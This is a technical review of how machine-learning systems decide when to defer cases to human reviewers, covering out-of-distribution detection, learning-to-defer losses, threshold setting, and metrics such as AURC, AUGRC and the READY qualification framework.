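Suppose a scan shows one of two known diseases or a third that was missing from the training set. Scan A is equally likely to show either known disease and cannot show the new one. Scan B has a 90% chance of showing the new disease, a 9% chance of the first known one and a 1% chance of the second. The model has no output for the new disease, so it divides all its probability between the two known ones. Its confidence is 50% on scan A and 90% on scan B. Any threshold between those figures sends scan A to a specialist and leaves scan B to the model, even though B is the one likely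 to show the new disease.

The cause is that the model normalises its probabilities over the known classes alone. Its probability for a known class is the true probability divided by one minus the chance of the new class, so confidence can rise as the new class becomes more likely. The proof covers the case in which only novelty matters and one class is missing. In that case, the best rule rejects an input when the model's confidence is *above* a limit that varies from input to input. In the paper's example, all the known classes are equally likely. With four of them, the top probability is 25% whether the chance of the new class is 1% or 99%, so a confidence threshold keeps all such inputs or none. Using the raw scores behind the probabilities does not help in general, because those scores carry no information about OOD inputs either.

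This proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, confidence separated digits from noise quite well. A real network's output on a new class may also not follow the ideal formula, and may do better or worse. Still, the proof means that an operator cannot infer from good performance on known classes that a confidence threshold will catch new ones.

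### Estimating the density ratio

The fuller rule requires *p*_out, but the operator usually has no sample of the inputs that will cause trouble. Many detectors therefore use only ordinary data and flag whatever is rare in it. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies an assumption that would justify this. If novel inputs are spread uniformly over the region of possible inputs, ranking inputs by their rarity in ordinary data gives the same order as ranking them by the density ratio. But whether inputs are uniform depends on how they are described, since brightness levels spread evenly on a linear scale are bunched on a logarithmic one.

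Franc and colleagues prove that, without some such assumption, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary examples can get reliably close to the best selector for every possible OOD distribution, however many examples it has. Roughly, the unfamiliar scans could turn out to be dark or bright, and these cases call for different selectors, but the same training scans are compatible with both.

To fix this, both groups propose recording unlabelled inputs from actual use. Narasimhan and colleagues train a network to tell ordinary training inputs from this recorded mixture. Its output gives the ratio of the mixture's density to the ordinary density. This ratio equals *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*(*x*), where *m* is the share of ordinary inputs in the mixture and *g*(*x*) is the density of the other inputs divided by the ordinary density. On inputs that are certain to be ordinary, *g* is zero, so the ratio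 equals *m*. If *m* is 0.9 and the measured ratio for some input is 1.1, then *g*(*x*) is (1.1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 2.

The method is also fragile when shift is rare. An error of 0.01 in the measured ratio changes *g* by 0.1 if 10% of the recorded inputs are shifted, but by 1 if only 1% are. The estimate also describes only the shift in the recording, and the next shift may be different. In experiments with small photographs, versions of the rule that used only ordinary data often did better than the version trained on the mixture when the OOD images in the test came from a different source than those in the recording.

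Those simpler versions replace the density ratio with an existing detector's score. The optimal rule is only optimal if its inputs are accurate, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. In these experiments, one of these versions had the lowest loss of all the methods when the unfamiliar images were house numbers and the highest when they were textures.

### Learning from the reviewer's record

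Learning to defer drops the assumption that the reviewer is perfect or equally good at everything. Its loss counts the errors of whoever makes the final decision, whether the model or the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a penalty for each consultation, which corresponds to the review cost *c*. The best rule is then to review *x* when the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than *c*/*L*. This is the break-even rule applied to a single case, and it reduces to Chow's rule if the reviewer never errs.

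A program cannot easily learn this rule by minimising the loss directly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that reduce the loss, but a count of errors changes only when a decision flips, so most small adjustments don't affect it. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. A model with *K* labels gets *K* + 1 outputs, and training rewards it for putting probability on the correct label and, if the expert was right on that example, also on "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, each output converges to a known value. If the best label has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the outputs for that label and "defer" are 0.7/1.9 and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.37 and 0.47. The "defer" output is larger, so the model correctly defers.

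Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent, meaning that the classifier and deferral rule that minimise it also minimise the system's actual errors. The guarantee applies when training can search over every possible function, so a real model of limited size may fall short of it.

It also leaves out the effort of review unless someone adds it. In one of their experiments on photographs, with human answers simulated from crowdworkers' labels, their learned rule reached 96.3% accuracy and a rule that compared confidence scores reached 95.1%. But the learned rule sent 48% of images to the person, while the confidence rule sent about 21%. The learned rule therefore needed roughly 23 extra reviews for each extra error it avoided, so it would be the better choice only if avoiding an error were worth more than 23 reviews.

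### What consistency does not guarantee

Later work has looked for guarantees that hold for models of limited size. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two. Realizable consistency means that if some model of the chosen type would make no errors together with the experts, minimising the surrogate finds such a model. A consistency bound limits the remaining gap in actual performance, given the remaining gap in the surrogate. Neither implies the other. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate and the earlier one-stage losses for several experts lack realizable consistency. Mao and colleagues construct a family of losses that has it, including one that also has a consistency bound.

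Even so, a loss with good guarantees can be hard to train. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to putting labels and experts in one shared set of outputs. In the example above, replacing the one reviewer with ten identical ones changes the outputs from 0.37 and 0.47 to 0.07 and 0.09. The order is still right, but the gap is much smaller, even though the problem is the same. Each correct expert also adds to the size of the training update, so easy cases that every reviewer gets right dominate training.

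Some remedies cause new problems. One recent loss rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right, which pushes down the scores of the others. A specialist who is excellent on a few rare cases may then never receive any of them. Montreuil and colleagues also point out that the simplest loss in Mao and colleagues' family measures only the total probability on correct options, so it does not rank those options. Their solution gives each expert a separate output that estimates that expert's chance of being right, and uses an ordinary classifier to predict the labels. In tests on pictures of clothing, it beat Mozannar and Sontag's type of loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

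Most of these difficulties are minor when there is only one reviewer, but they matter when a gate also has to choose among a general radiologist, a retina specialist and a second model.

### Training the model and the gate together or separately

One-stage training fits the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can concentrate on cases the reviewer handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the reviewer labels the larger group perfectly. No single straight line separates the classes in both groups, so a linear model trained on all the cases does badly on both, but one that ignores the reviewer's group can do well on the other. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, their method beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. The gain appeared only when they dropped the examples the reviewer got right from the part of the loss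 that trains the model to predict labels. The version that the consistency theorem covers, which keeps those examples, only matched separate training.

Two-stage or post-hoc training keeps an existing model fixed and learns only when to defer. This is often the only choice for an operator who buys a model from a vendor. It also simplifies comparison with an ungated system, because both systems use the same model. A model from one-stage training may be poor on the cases it has learned to leave to people, so comparing it with and without its gate would overstate the gate's benefit. The fair comparison is with a separate model trained to work alone. For the same reason, a one-stage system is at greater risk of errors if reviewers become unavailable.

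*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proposes a post-hoc method that reweights the data in two ways, once towards inputs on which the model does well and once towards inputs on which the expert does well. It defers an input when the ratio of its density under the expert's version to its density under the model's version is high enough. This ratio differs from the density ratio of OOD to ordinary inputs. In the simplest form, the weights are exponential in the expected loss, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the model's and the expert's expected losses, and thresholding it gives the same decisions as the optimal rule above. An operator can change the share of deferred cases by moving the threshold, without retraining.

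### Paying for experts, in training and in use

Every learned rule needs examples of how reviewers decide, and these cost money too. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce this cost by consulting at most one expert on each training example, and only when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of consulting every expert with less than 40% of the queries. In theory, the number of queries can grow with the square root of the number of examples instead of in proportion to it, if some rule in the chosen class is nearly perfect and at least one expert is right on every example. That last condition is most likely to fail on difficult shifted cases.

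Limits on reviews in daily use are a different problem. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how a system can learn who is good at what while respecting each person's long-run workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the queue and accounts for waiting as well as review. The cost of a review then varies, because a case that joins a long queue delays others. If congestion raised the effective cost in the worked example from 5 to 20, Chow's cutoff would rise from a 5% chance of error to 20%. A gate that accounts for waiting therefore requires a higher chance of error before it sends a case to review as the queue grows, which is worrying if a shift made the queue long.

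### When plain confidence is enough

A learned deferral rule is often unnecessary. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that deferring the model's least confident cases works as well as the optimal rule if the model's chance of being right and its advantage over the reviewer rank cases in the same order. This is true, for instance, when the reviewer's error rate is the same on every case. The result is about the model's true chance of being right, so it applies to reported confidence only if the two rank cases in the same order.

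The condition fails when the reviewer is a specialist. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one kind of case and 70% on another, while the reviewer is right 65% of the time on the first and 95% on the second. A confidence rule sends the first kind to the reviewer, which raises accuracy on those cases by 5 percentage points, but sending the second kind would raise it by 25. The condition also fails when some labels are close to random, because the model's confidence is correctly low on those cases and the reviewer can do no better.

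Distribution shift can violate the condition in two ways. First, the model's confidence reflects the training distribution, so a reported 90% may correspond to 90% accuracy on the old scanner and 60% on the new one. A confidence rule would then treat scans from both alike, although review is worth far more on the new scanner's. Second, the reviewer's error rate may change by a different amount than the model's. If specialists find the new scanner's images as hard as the model does, the least confident cases are no longer the ones where they help most.

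Jitkrittum and colleagues tested post-hoc rules meant to fix this. They trained a small network on labelled examples to predict, from the first model's output, how much more likely a second model was to be right. To simulate shift, they trained both models on photographs in which some classes had 500 examples and others 50, then tested them on equal numbers from each class. The larger second model did better on the rare classes, and the learned rule's advantage over plain confidence grew as the training data became more imbalanced.

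This is limited evidence for a gate with human review, because the "expert" was another neural network and the shift changed only how common each class was. Unfamiliar inputs were left to future work. In another test, one of the learned rules fitted its training examples closely but did much worse on new ones. A rule that uses old cases to learn where reviewers help can also go out of date. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists degradation under shift among the main weaknesses of current methods.

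### Setting and updating the threshold

Chow's rule gives a threshold only if the score is an accurate probability. Most OOD scores are distances or other quantities with no natural scale, so people usually set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on ordinary data. The clinic could score 2,000 ordinary scans that it did not use in training and set the threshold to flag the 100 most unusual. The false-alarm rate *f* is then about 5%, as long as ordinary scans stay the same.

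This gives no information about the detection rate *d*. *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that, with thresholds of this kind, detectors on a standard benchmark accepted between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs as ordinary, so the detection rate ranged from 68% down to 9%. In the worked example, a drop of about that size raised the break-even shift frequency nearly sevenfold.

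Yamada and colleagues instead use reviewers' labels to control the miss rate, 1 − *d*. They call it the false positive rate because they treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. A person labels every flagged input, and a random 20% of the unflagged ones, as ordinary or OOD. Each OOD input found in the random audit counts five times, because the audit covers only a fifth of the unflagged inputs. If reviewers find 40 OOD inputs among the flagged cases and 2 in the audit, the estimated total is 50, of which the detector missed 10, so the estimated miss rate is 20%.

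The system then adds a margin for statistical error to the estimate. It picks the threshold that lets through the most ordinary inputs while keeping this total below a limit, such as 5%. The margin has to be wider than a standard confidence interval because the system repeats this check many times and because earlier thresholds determined which inputs got labels. The system also retrains its scoring function on the OOD inputs reviewers find. In tests with a fixed kind of OOD input, the miss rate stayed below 5%. In some of these tests, the share of ordinary inputs that were not sent to review was more than 40% higher than with an adaptive threshold alone.

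The system starts with no OOD examples, so the margin is too wide for any threshold to qualify and the system flags every input. By the rough 3/*n* rule, a 5% limit requires at least 60 OOD cases. If 1% of inputs are shifted, humans would have to review about 6,000 inputs to find 60 OOD cases, and Yamada and colleagues' margin requires more.

The audits can also cost more than the gate saves when shift is rare. Suppose the gate in the worked example audits 20% of unflagged cases and the auditors' decisions replace the model's. At 1% shift, the audits have a net cost of about 0.55 per incoming case, seven times what the gate saves. At 10% shift, their net cost is about 0.32, while the gate saves 2.1. An operator who expects little shift would have to audit far fewer cases and accept that the threshold will adapt slowly.

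The guarantee assumes that reviewers label accurately and that the kind of OOD input does not change. Yamada and colleagues also tested a change in OOD input by switching the source of OOD images after 50,000 inputs. When the new images were harder to tell from ordinary ones, the miss rate rose above the limit until the system had collected enough of them. Using only recent examples shortened this period but widened the margin, so more ordinary inputs went to review.

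## How selective prediction and deferral are measured

A gate's mistakes depend on its threshold, so comparing two gates requires either fixing the threshold or averaging over many. The common measures do this in different ways, and most don't account for the reviewer.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Selective risk at fixed coverage | If the model keeps a set share of cases, how often is it wrong on them? |
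| Coverage at fixed risk | How many cases can the model keep before its error rate on them passes a limit? |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) | What is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage? |
| Area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) | What is the average rate of silent failures over all levels of coverage? |
| Failure AUROC | How often does a correct answer get higher confidence than a wrong one? |
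| Team accuracy at a given deferral rate | How often is the final decision right, whoever makes it? |
| Expected cost | What do errors and reviews together cost per incoming case? |

### Measures at one threshold

At its current threshold, the eye clinic's model keeps 87.5% of scans and misreads 4.9% of those. The clinic can report this as a selective risk of 4.9% at a fixed coverage of 87.5%. If it has set a 5% limit on selective risk, it can instead choose the threshold that keeps the most scans within that limit and report the coverage. Selective risk is the right figure to give a patient whose scan no specialist has seen.

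Selective risk can mislead as a measure of the whole system because its denominator is the number of cases the model keeps. Suppose the clinic makes the gate so strict that the model keeps only 10 scans in 1,000 and misreads one. Selective risk doubles to 10%, although silent failures fall from 43 to 1. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines generalized risk, which divides silent failures by all incoming cases. In this example, generalized risk falls from 4.3% to 0.1%.

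Generalized risk is also the form in which the model's errors enter the expected cost per incoming case:

*L* × generalized risk + (1 − coverage)(*c* + *Lh*)

If a wrong referral costs 100 and a reading costs 5, the clinic's gate has an expected cost of 5.9, with 4.3 from silent failures and 1.6 from reviews. The ungated model costs 8.5 and full review costs 13. Expected cost lets an operator compare these options directly, but calculating it requires values for *c*, *L* and *h*. Researchers testing a new confidence score usually have none of these values, so they average over thresholds instead.

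### Averaging over thresholds

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, the curve stays near zero while the model keeps only its most confident answers, then rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, is the most widely used summary. AUGRC replaces selective risk with generalized risk, and lower values are better for both.

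Suppose a model makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and only the fifth is wrong. Selective risk is zero when the model keeps up to four answers, 1/5 for five answers, 1/6 for six, and so on to 1/10 for all ten. These ten values average 0.085. Generalized risk is zero for up to four answers and 1/10 for five or more, which averages 0.06.

If the wrong answer is instead the most confident one, selective risk is 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and AURC rises to 0.293, about 3.5 times its previous value. Generalized risk is 1/10 throughout, so AUGRC rises to 0.10, about 1.7 times its previous value. In this example, moving an error up one rank always adds 0.01 to AUGRC, while the increase in AURC ranges from 0.011 for a move from rank 10 to rank 9 to 0.1 for a move from rank 2 to rank 1.

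Failure AUROC is the figure that Krumpl and colleagues used to test whether detectors flag a model's errors, and guessing gives 0.5. It measures only the ranking, so a model that is wrong half the time can match one that is almost always right. AUGRC combines it with the model's accuracy *a*:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

AUGRC also has a direct meaning. Draw one case at random and set the threshold at the confidence of another random case. AUGRC is the chance that the first case is wrong and gets through. For the clinic's model, which is 91.5% accurate, a useless confidence score would give 0.0425 and a perfect one 0.0036. (The formula assumes a large number of cases, so it differs slightly from the ten-case counts.)

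### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

1. It responds both to the model's accuracy and to how well the confidence score ranks errors.
2. Improving one of these while the other stays fixed always improves the measure.
3. Its judgement of the ranking depends on how many swaps separate the actual order from the best one.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one computed outside the model.
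5. It works with any definition of error, such as the overlap scores that researchers use for outlined tumours.

By their analysis, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC ignores accuracy and handles only right-or-wrong errors. General scores for probability forecasts, such as the Brier score, mix the ranking with the question of whether the probabilities are literally accurate, and they cannot handle a score from outside the model. AURC fails the second and third requirements. Ten predictions are enough to show how:

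| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The system with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has a better AURC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, even though it is less accurate and does worse at ranking its errors.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. On a standard set of small photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The better method made 446 errors, and a handful of high-confidence ones accounted for its poor score. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

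They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures. The top three differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. Rankings under each measure were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But some of the differences arose indirectly, because they also used each measure to choose the training settings for each method. On wildlife photographs under shift, one method came 4th by AURC and 10th by AUGRC, but 10th by both when the settings were the same.

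AUGRC is a better default than AURC for judging a gate. AURC gives extra weight to very confident errors, which one could defend because no reasonable threshold will catch them, but AUGRC already counts such an error at every threshold that lets it through. In the cost model, when a wrong referral reaches the patient, the loss is *L* whether the model was 90% or 99% confident. An operator who thinks confident errors do more harm, perhaps because staff are less likely to question them later, could explicitly assign them a larger *L*.

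### What the area measures leave out

Neither area includes the price of a review. Averaged over all levels of coverage, every gate sends half the cases to a person, so the total cost of review is the same for every gate and doesn't affect the comparison. In practice, however, an operator picks one threshold based on the price of a review.

The two earlier systems have the same accuracy (80%), failure AUROC and AUGRC (0.11), but which one costs less to operate depends on the price of a review. In this example, an error costs 100 and the reviewer is perfect. If a review costs 5, the operator of the system with errors at ranks 5 and 6 should keep the four most confident answers and review the rest, which costs 3 per case. For the system with errors at ranks 1 and 10, the best policy is to review everything, which costs 5 per case. If a review costs 30, the system with errors at ranks 1 and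 10 costs less, at 13 per case compared with 18, because reviewing only its least confident answer catches one of its two errors.

Limited review capacity causes a similar problem. A company that can review only 5% of its cases will run at 95% coverage or more, so its performance at 30% coverage is irrelevant. The area metrics still weight both coverage levels equally. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC over the relevant range of coverage.

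The areas also count a rejected case as harmless, which assumes that the reviewer never errs. For the clinic, this leaves out the specialists' 10 errors.

Every measure so far depends on the share of shifted cases in the test set. Of the scans it keeps, the clinic's model misreads 4.1% of those from the old scanner and 40% of those from the new one. With the same threshold, selective risk is 4.1% when no scans come from the new scanner, 4.9% when 10% do and 7.1% when 30% do.

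The effect is strongest in tests that include new classes, because the model gets every new-class image wrong. If half of a test set comes from new classes, AUGRC cannot fall below 0.125, even with a perfect detector. If three-quarters does, the minimum is 0.28. In Traub and colleagues' results for one model, the simplest confidence score had an AUGRC of 0.166 when the test added photographs of other objects and 0.291 when it added house numbers. House numbers look less like the training photographs and should be easier to detect, so the higher figure probably reflects a larger share of new-class images more than a worse ranking. Benchmarks rank detectors on such mixes of known and new classes, and few operators will meet the same mix in use.

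### Scoring the model and the reviewer together

Several measures put some of this back by scoring the final decision. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, developed theirs for content moderation, where the number of moderators is the main constraint. They fix a review fraction α, send the highest-scoring α of comments to a moderator who is always right, and let the model decide the rest. The accuracy of the combination is then:

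team accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency, the quantity *e*_F in the break-even rule, is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. The clinic's model is 91.5% accurate and misread 33.6% of the 12.5% of scans it handed over, so perfect specialists would raise team accuracy to 95.7%. Subtracting the specialists' 8% error rate from the review efficiency leaves a net gain on 25.6% of those scans, so the actual team accuracy is 94.7%.

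Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Only about 2.5% of the news comments in Kivlichan and colleagues' test were toxic, so a model that called every comment harmless would be right about 97.5% of the time. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer a metric that corrects the model's output on the reviewed comments, then measures how well the system separates toxic from harmless comments across all toxicity cutoffs. They also found that the Brier score did not correlate well with the combined performance of the model and its reviewers.

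The test includes a real shift, since the models learned from Wikipedia discussions written between 2004 and 2015 and then classified comments posted on about 50 news sites between 2015 and 2017. But the measure keeps the review workload constant, because it ranks the whole test set before any comments are selected for review. A live gate needs a threshold fixed in advance, so a shift can send moderators far more comments than they can read.

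In live use, the operator may have the model's decision on the cases it kept and the human's on the rest, but not both on the same case. Comparing the two accuracies directly would be unfair to the reviewers, who get the harder cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses regression discontinuity, a method from economics that compares outcomes just above and just below the threshold. Cases there should be alike except for who decided them, so the difference in outcomes estimates the effect of deferring a borderline case. An operator can compare this estimate with *c*/*L* to decide whether to move the threshold, but it gives no information about cases far from the threshold. The method also requires the detector's scores.

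### Putting a price on errors

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, score a correct answer from the model as 1, a wrong answer as −*k*, and a case handed to a person as 0. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 80% if *k* is 4. With a perfect reviewer, *k* equals *L*/*c* − 1, where *L* is the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review, so costs of 100 and 5 give *k* = 19. Their experiments used values of *k* up to 10.

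In one set of tests, models learned to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product and then classified reviews of another kind, a mild shift. The table shows the average value per case on electronics reviews for the most accurate of the original models and for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

| | Accuracy | Value, *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 10, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
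| Neural network | 81% | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 76% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

At *k* = 10 the more accurate model has negative value, so the company would do better to hand every review to a person. Larger language models had the same problem. SieBERT was 84% accurate on the same reviews and had a value of −0.70 at *k* = 10, while GPT-3 was 82% accurate and had a value of 0.05.

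Sayin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that ranking models by accuracy amounts to assuming that errors carry no penalty. With two classes and *k* = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model answers everything and value ranks models exactly as accuracy does. Accuracy becomes misleading when the penalty for an error is several times the gain from a correct answer, as it is in most settings where anyone would consider a gate.

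They also tested a standard cost-weighted error rate, which requires the model to answer every case. With misses weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, the neural network had a lower error rate than logistic regression on electronics reviews (1.44 against 1.75). But when both models could hand over cases, logistic regression had the higher value (0.28 against −0.24). A measure with no reject option can therefore rank models wrongly even if it weights errors correctly.

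The last column of the table helps explain the negative values. Recalibration, which rescales a model's confidence to match how often it is right, raised the network from −0.58 to zero. Much of the loss came from overconfidence, which put too many wrong answers above the threshold. An operator with labelled cases could have avoided this loss by raising the threshold. However, calibration alone cannot fix errors of ranking, and Rabanser (2025) shows why in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. He measures how far a model falls short of a perfect ranking, which would put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, and splits the gap into five sources of error. In the product-review tests, the recalibrated network reached zero by keeping almost none of its answers, so it saved almost no work.

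Benchmarks that penalize uncertain and confident wrong answers equally give developers no reason to build models that signal uncertainty. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with measures that credit deferral as correct and count only confident wrong answers as failures. The gap between this score and the ordinary one shows how many of a model's errors were flagged as uncertain.

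The paper applied this to six leading models that screened 2,729 studies for relevance to five systematic reviews. The model with the highest ordinary recall, the share of relevant studies found, was among the weakest on the new measures. It confidently included far too many studies and almost never deferred. The best-calibrated model ranked first on every new measure at every confidence threshold.

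If every deferral counts as correct, the score equals team accuracy with a reviewer who is always right and costs nothing. A model that defers every case then scores 100%, so the score is useful only when reported with the deferral rate.

### Qualifying a whole system before deployment

The fullest attempt to combine these elements comes from the AI data company Scale AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published in September, ask what share of an AI agent's work a person must review for the combined system to reach a required reliability. Reliability here is team accuracy:

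reliability = coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's success rate

A policy's cost is the price of running the agent on every case plus the price of reviewing each case the agent hands over. If both prices are constant, the cheapest acceptable policy is the one with the fewest reviews.

The evaluator runs the agent on a set of development cases and finds the threshold that meets the reliability target with the least human review. The evaluator then freezes that threshold, applies it to held-out cases, and calculates a lower confidence bound on reliability. Held-out cases are needed because a threshold chosen this way has often met the target on the development cases by chance. The system qualifies only if the bound is above the target. If it fails, the evaluator needs fresh cases for another attempt.

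Chatrath and colleagues tested this on 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence as a percentage. The gate compares this percentage with the threshold. They used half of the cases for development and half for the final test.

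Two agents had nearly the same accuracy on the development cases, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its failures were ranked better, with a failure AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and failure AUROC were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12), so a buyer could not have used accuracy alone to tell which agent needs less supervision.

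To allow for luck, the evaluators required 81% reliability on the development cases, five points above the target. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. Reviewers picking cases at random would have had to read nearly half of them to bring either agent to 81%. Choosing cases by GPT-5.4's stated confidence saved a modest amount of that work, and choosing by Sonnet 5's saved much more.

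GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of cases, but it failed the held-out test because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels, and no threshold the gate could set between them met the target, so it qualified only with a person reviewing every case.

Coarse confidence levels also make a comparison at one target unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's ranking was better, yet Qwen needed 61.9% of cases reviewed and MiniMax needed 33.9%. The target was 76% reliability, but Qwen's nearest available threshold gave 87.4%. Sonnet 5 also overshot, at 85.6%. The ten-point gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 may therefore be larger or smaller at another target, so the full curve of review rate against reliability is a better comparison.

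The study's weakest evidence is about human review. No clinician reviewed the cases that the agents handed over. The study assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time, which also caps every policy's reliability at 90%. It reports the lowest review success rate at which each system would still qualify: 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reviewers may not reach 89%, since the gate hands over the cases that the agents found hard. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' success rate and use it in the same formula.

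READY also sets a reliability target, whereas the break-even rule assigns a cost to errors. A target suits a company that must meet a contractual or legal standard, but meeting it does not mean the standard is worth its cost. The cheapest policy that reaches 76% may still leave many errors that review could prevent for less than they cost. The framework allows a limit on severe losses, but the clinical study did not use one.

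### When the test cases stop being representative

READY's confidence bound assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the same population as future cases. The clinical study split its 750 cases at random into development and held-out halves, so both had the same mix of cases. The held-out test can therefore show whether the threshold was overfitted to the development cases, but not what would happen under distribution shift.

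Suppose the eye clinic qualifies its gate at a 94% target, using a sample in which 10% of the scans come from the new scanner. The final decision, including any mistakes by specialists, is wrong on 4.3% of the old scanner's scans and 14.4% of the new one's, so reliability is 94.7%, ignoring sampling error. If the new scanner's share rises above about 17%, reliability falls below the target, even if the model, the gate and the specialists stay the same. At a 30% share, reliability is 92.7%, and specialists must read 27.5% of scans, up from 12.5%.

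A representative sample also contains few shifted cases if shift is rare, so a high score mostly reflects performance on ordinary cases. If 1% of cases are shifted, a test set of 375 would include about four of them. Even if the system handled all four correctly, its true error rate on shifted cases could be above 50%.

Chatrath and colleagues accept the limitation. Their rules require the agent to be rerun and requalified after a material change in the population. But someone has to notice the change first, and the original certificate does not detect it. An operator who expects more shift could deliberately collect shifted cases and measure reliability and review load on them separately. The result for any shift frequency is then a weighted average of the results for shifted and unshifted cases, as in the clinic's example. This works only for kinds of shift that the operator has already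 seen.

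## Benchmark tests of detectors and confidence scores under shift

A gate can only be as good as the score it compares with its threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, most of which don't require retraining the model. These scores measure different things, so they miss different inputs.

### How detectors compute a score

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The simplest confidence score is the largest probability, and a closely related score is the entropy of the probabilities. Both scores show low confidence when an input falls between known classes, but they miss inputs that the model confidently misclassifies, including inputs from new classes for which a confidence threshold can, in theory, fail completely.

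Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the result. Logits of 12, 10 and 10 give the same largest probability (79%) as logits of 4, 2 and 2. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit or the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The energy score is 12.2 in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

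Ensemble methods compare the predictions of several networks, or of several runs of one network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The usual disagreement score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks each give 50% to each of two classes. The score is zero because the predictions match, although both predictions indicate an ambiguous image. If one network instead gives 100% to the first class and the other gives 100% to the second, the average is still 50–50, but the score is as high as it can be. Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and the score then stays low.

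Distance methods use the activations of a hidden layer, called features. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of an input with features φ(*x*) is its distance to the nearest class mean:

min_c (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c)

The covariance gives a gap more weight in directions where training inputs vary little. If the directions are independent, a gap of 2 adds 16 to the score where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 where it is 4. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest training examples instead of to the class means. Both kinds miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of training inputs. For example, training a network to tell cats from trucks does little to make it preserve the details that separate cats from dogs.

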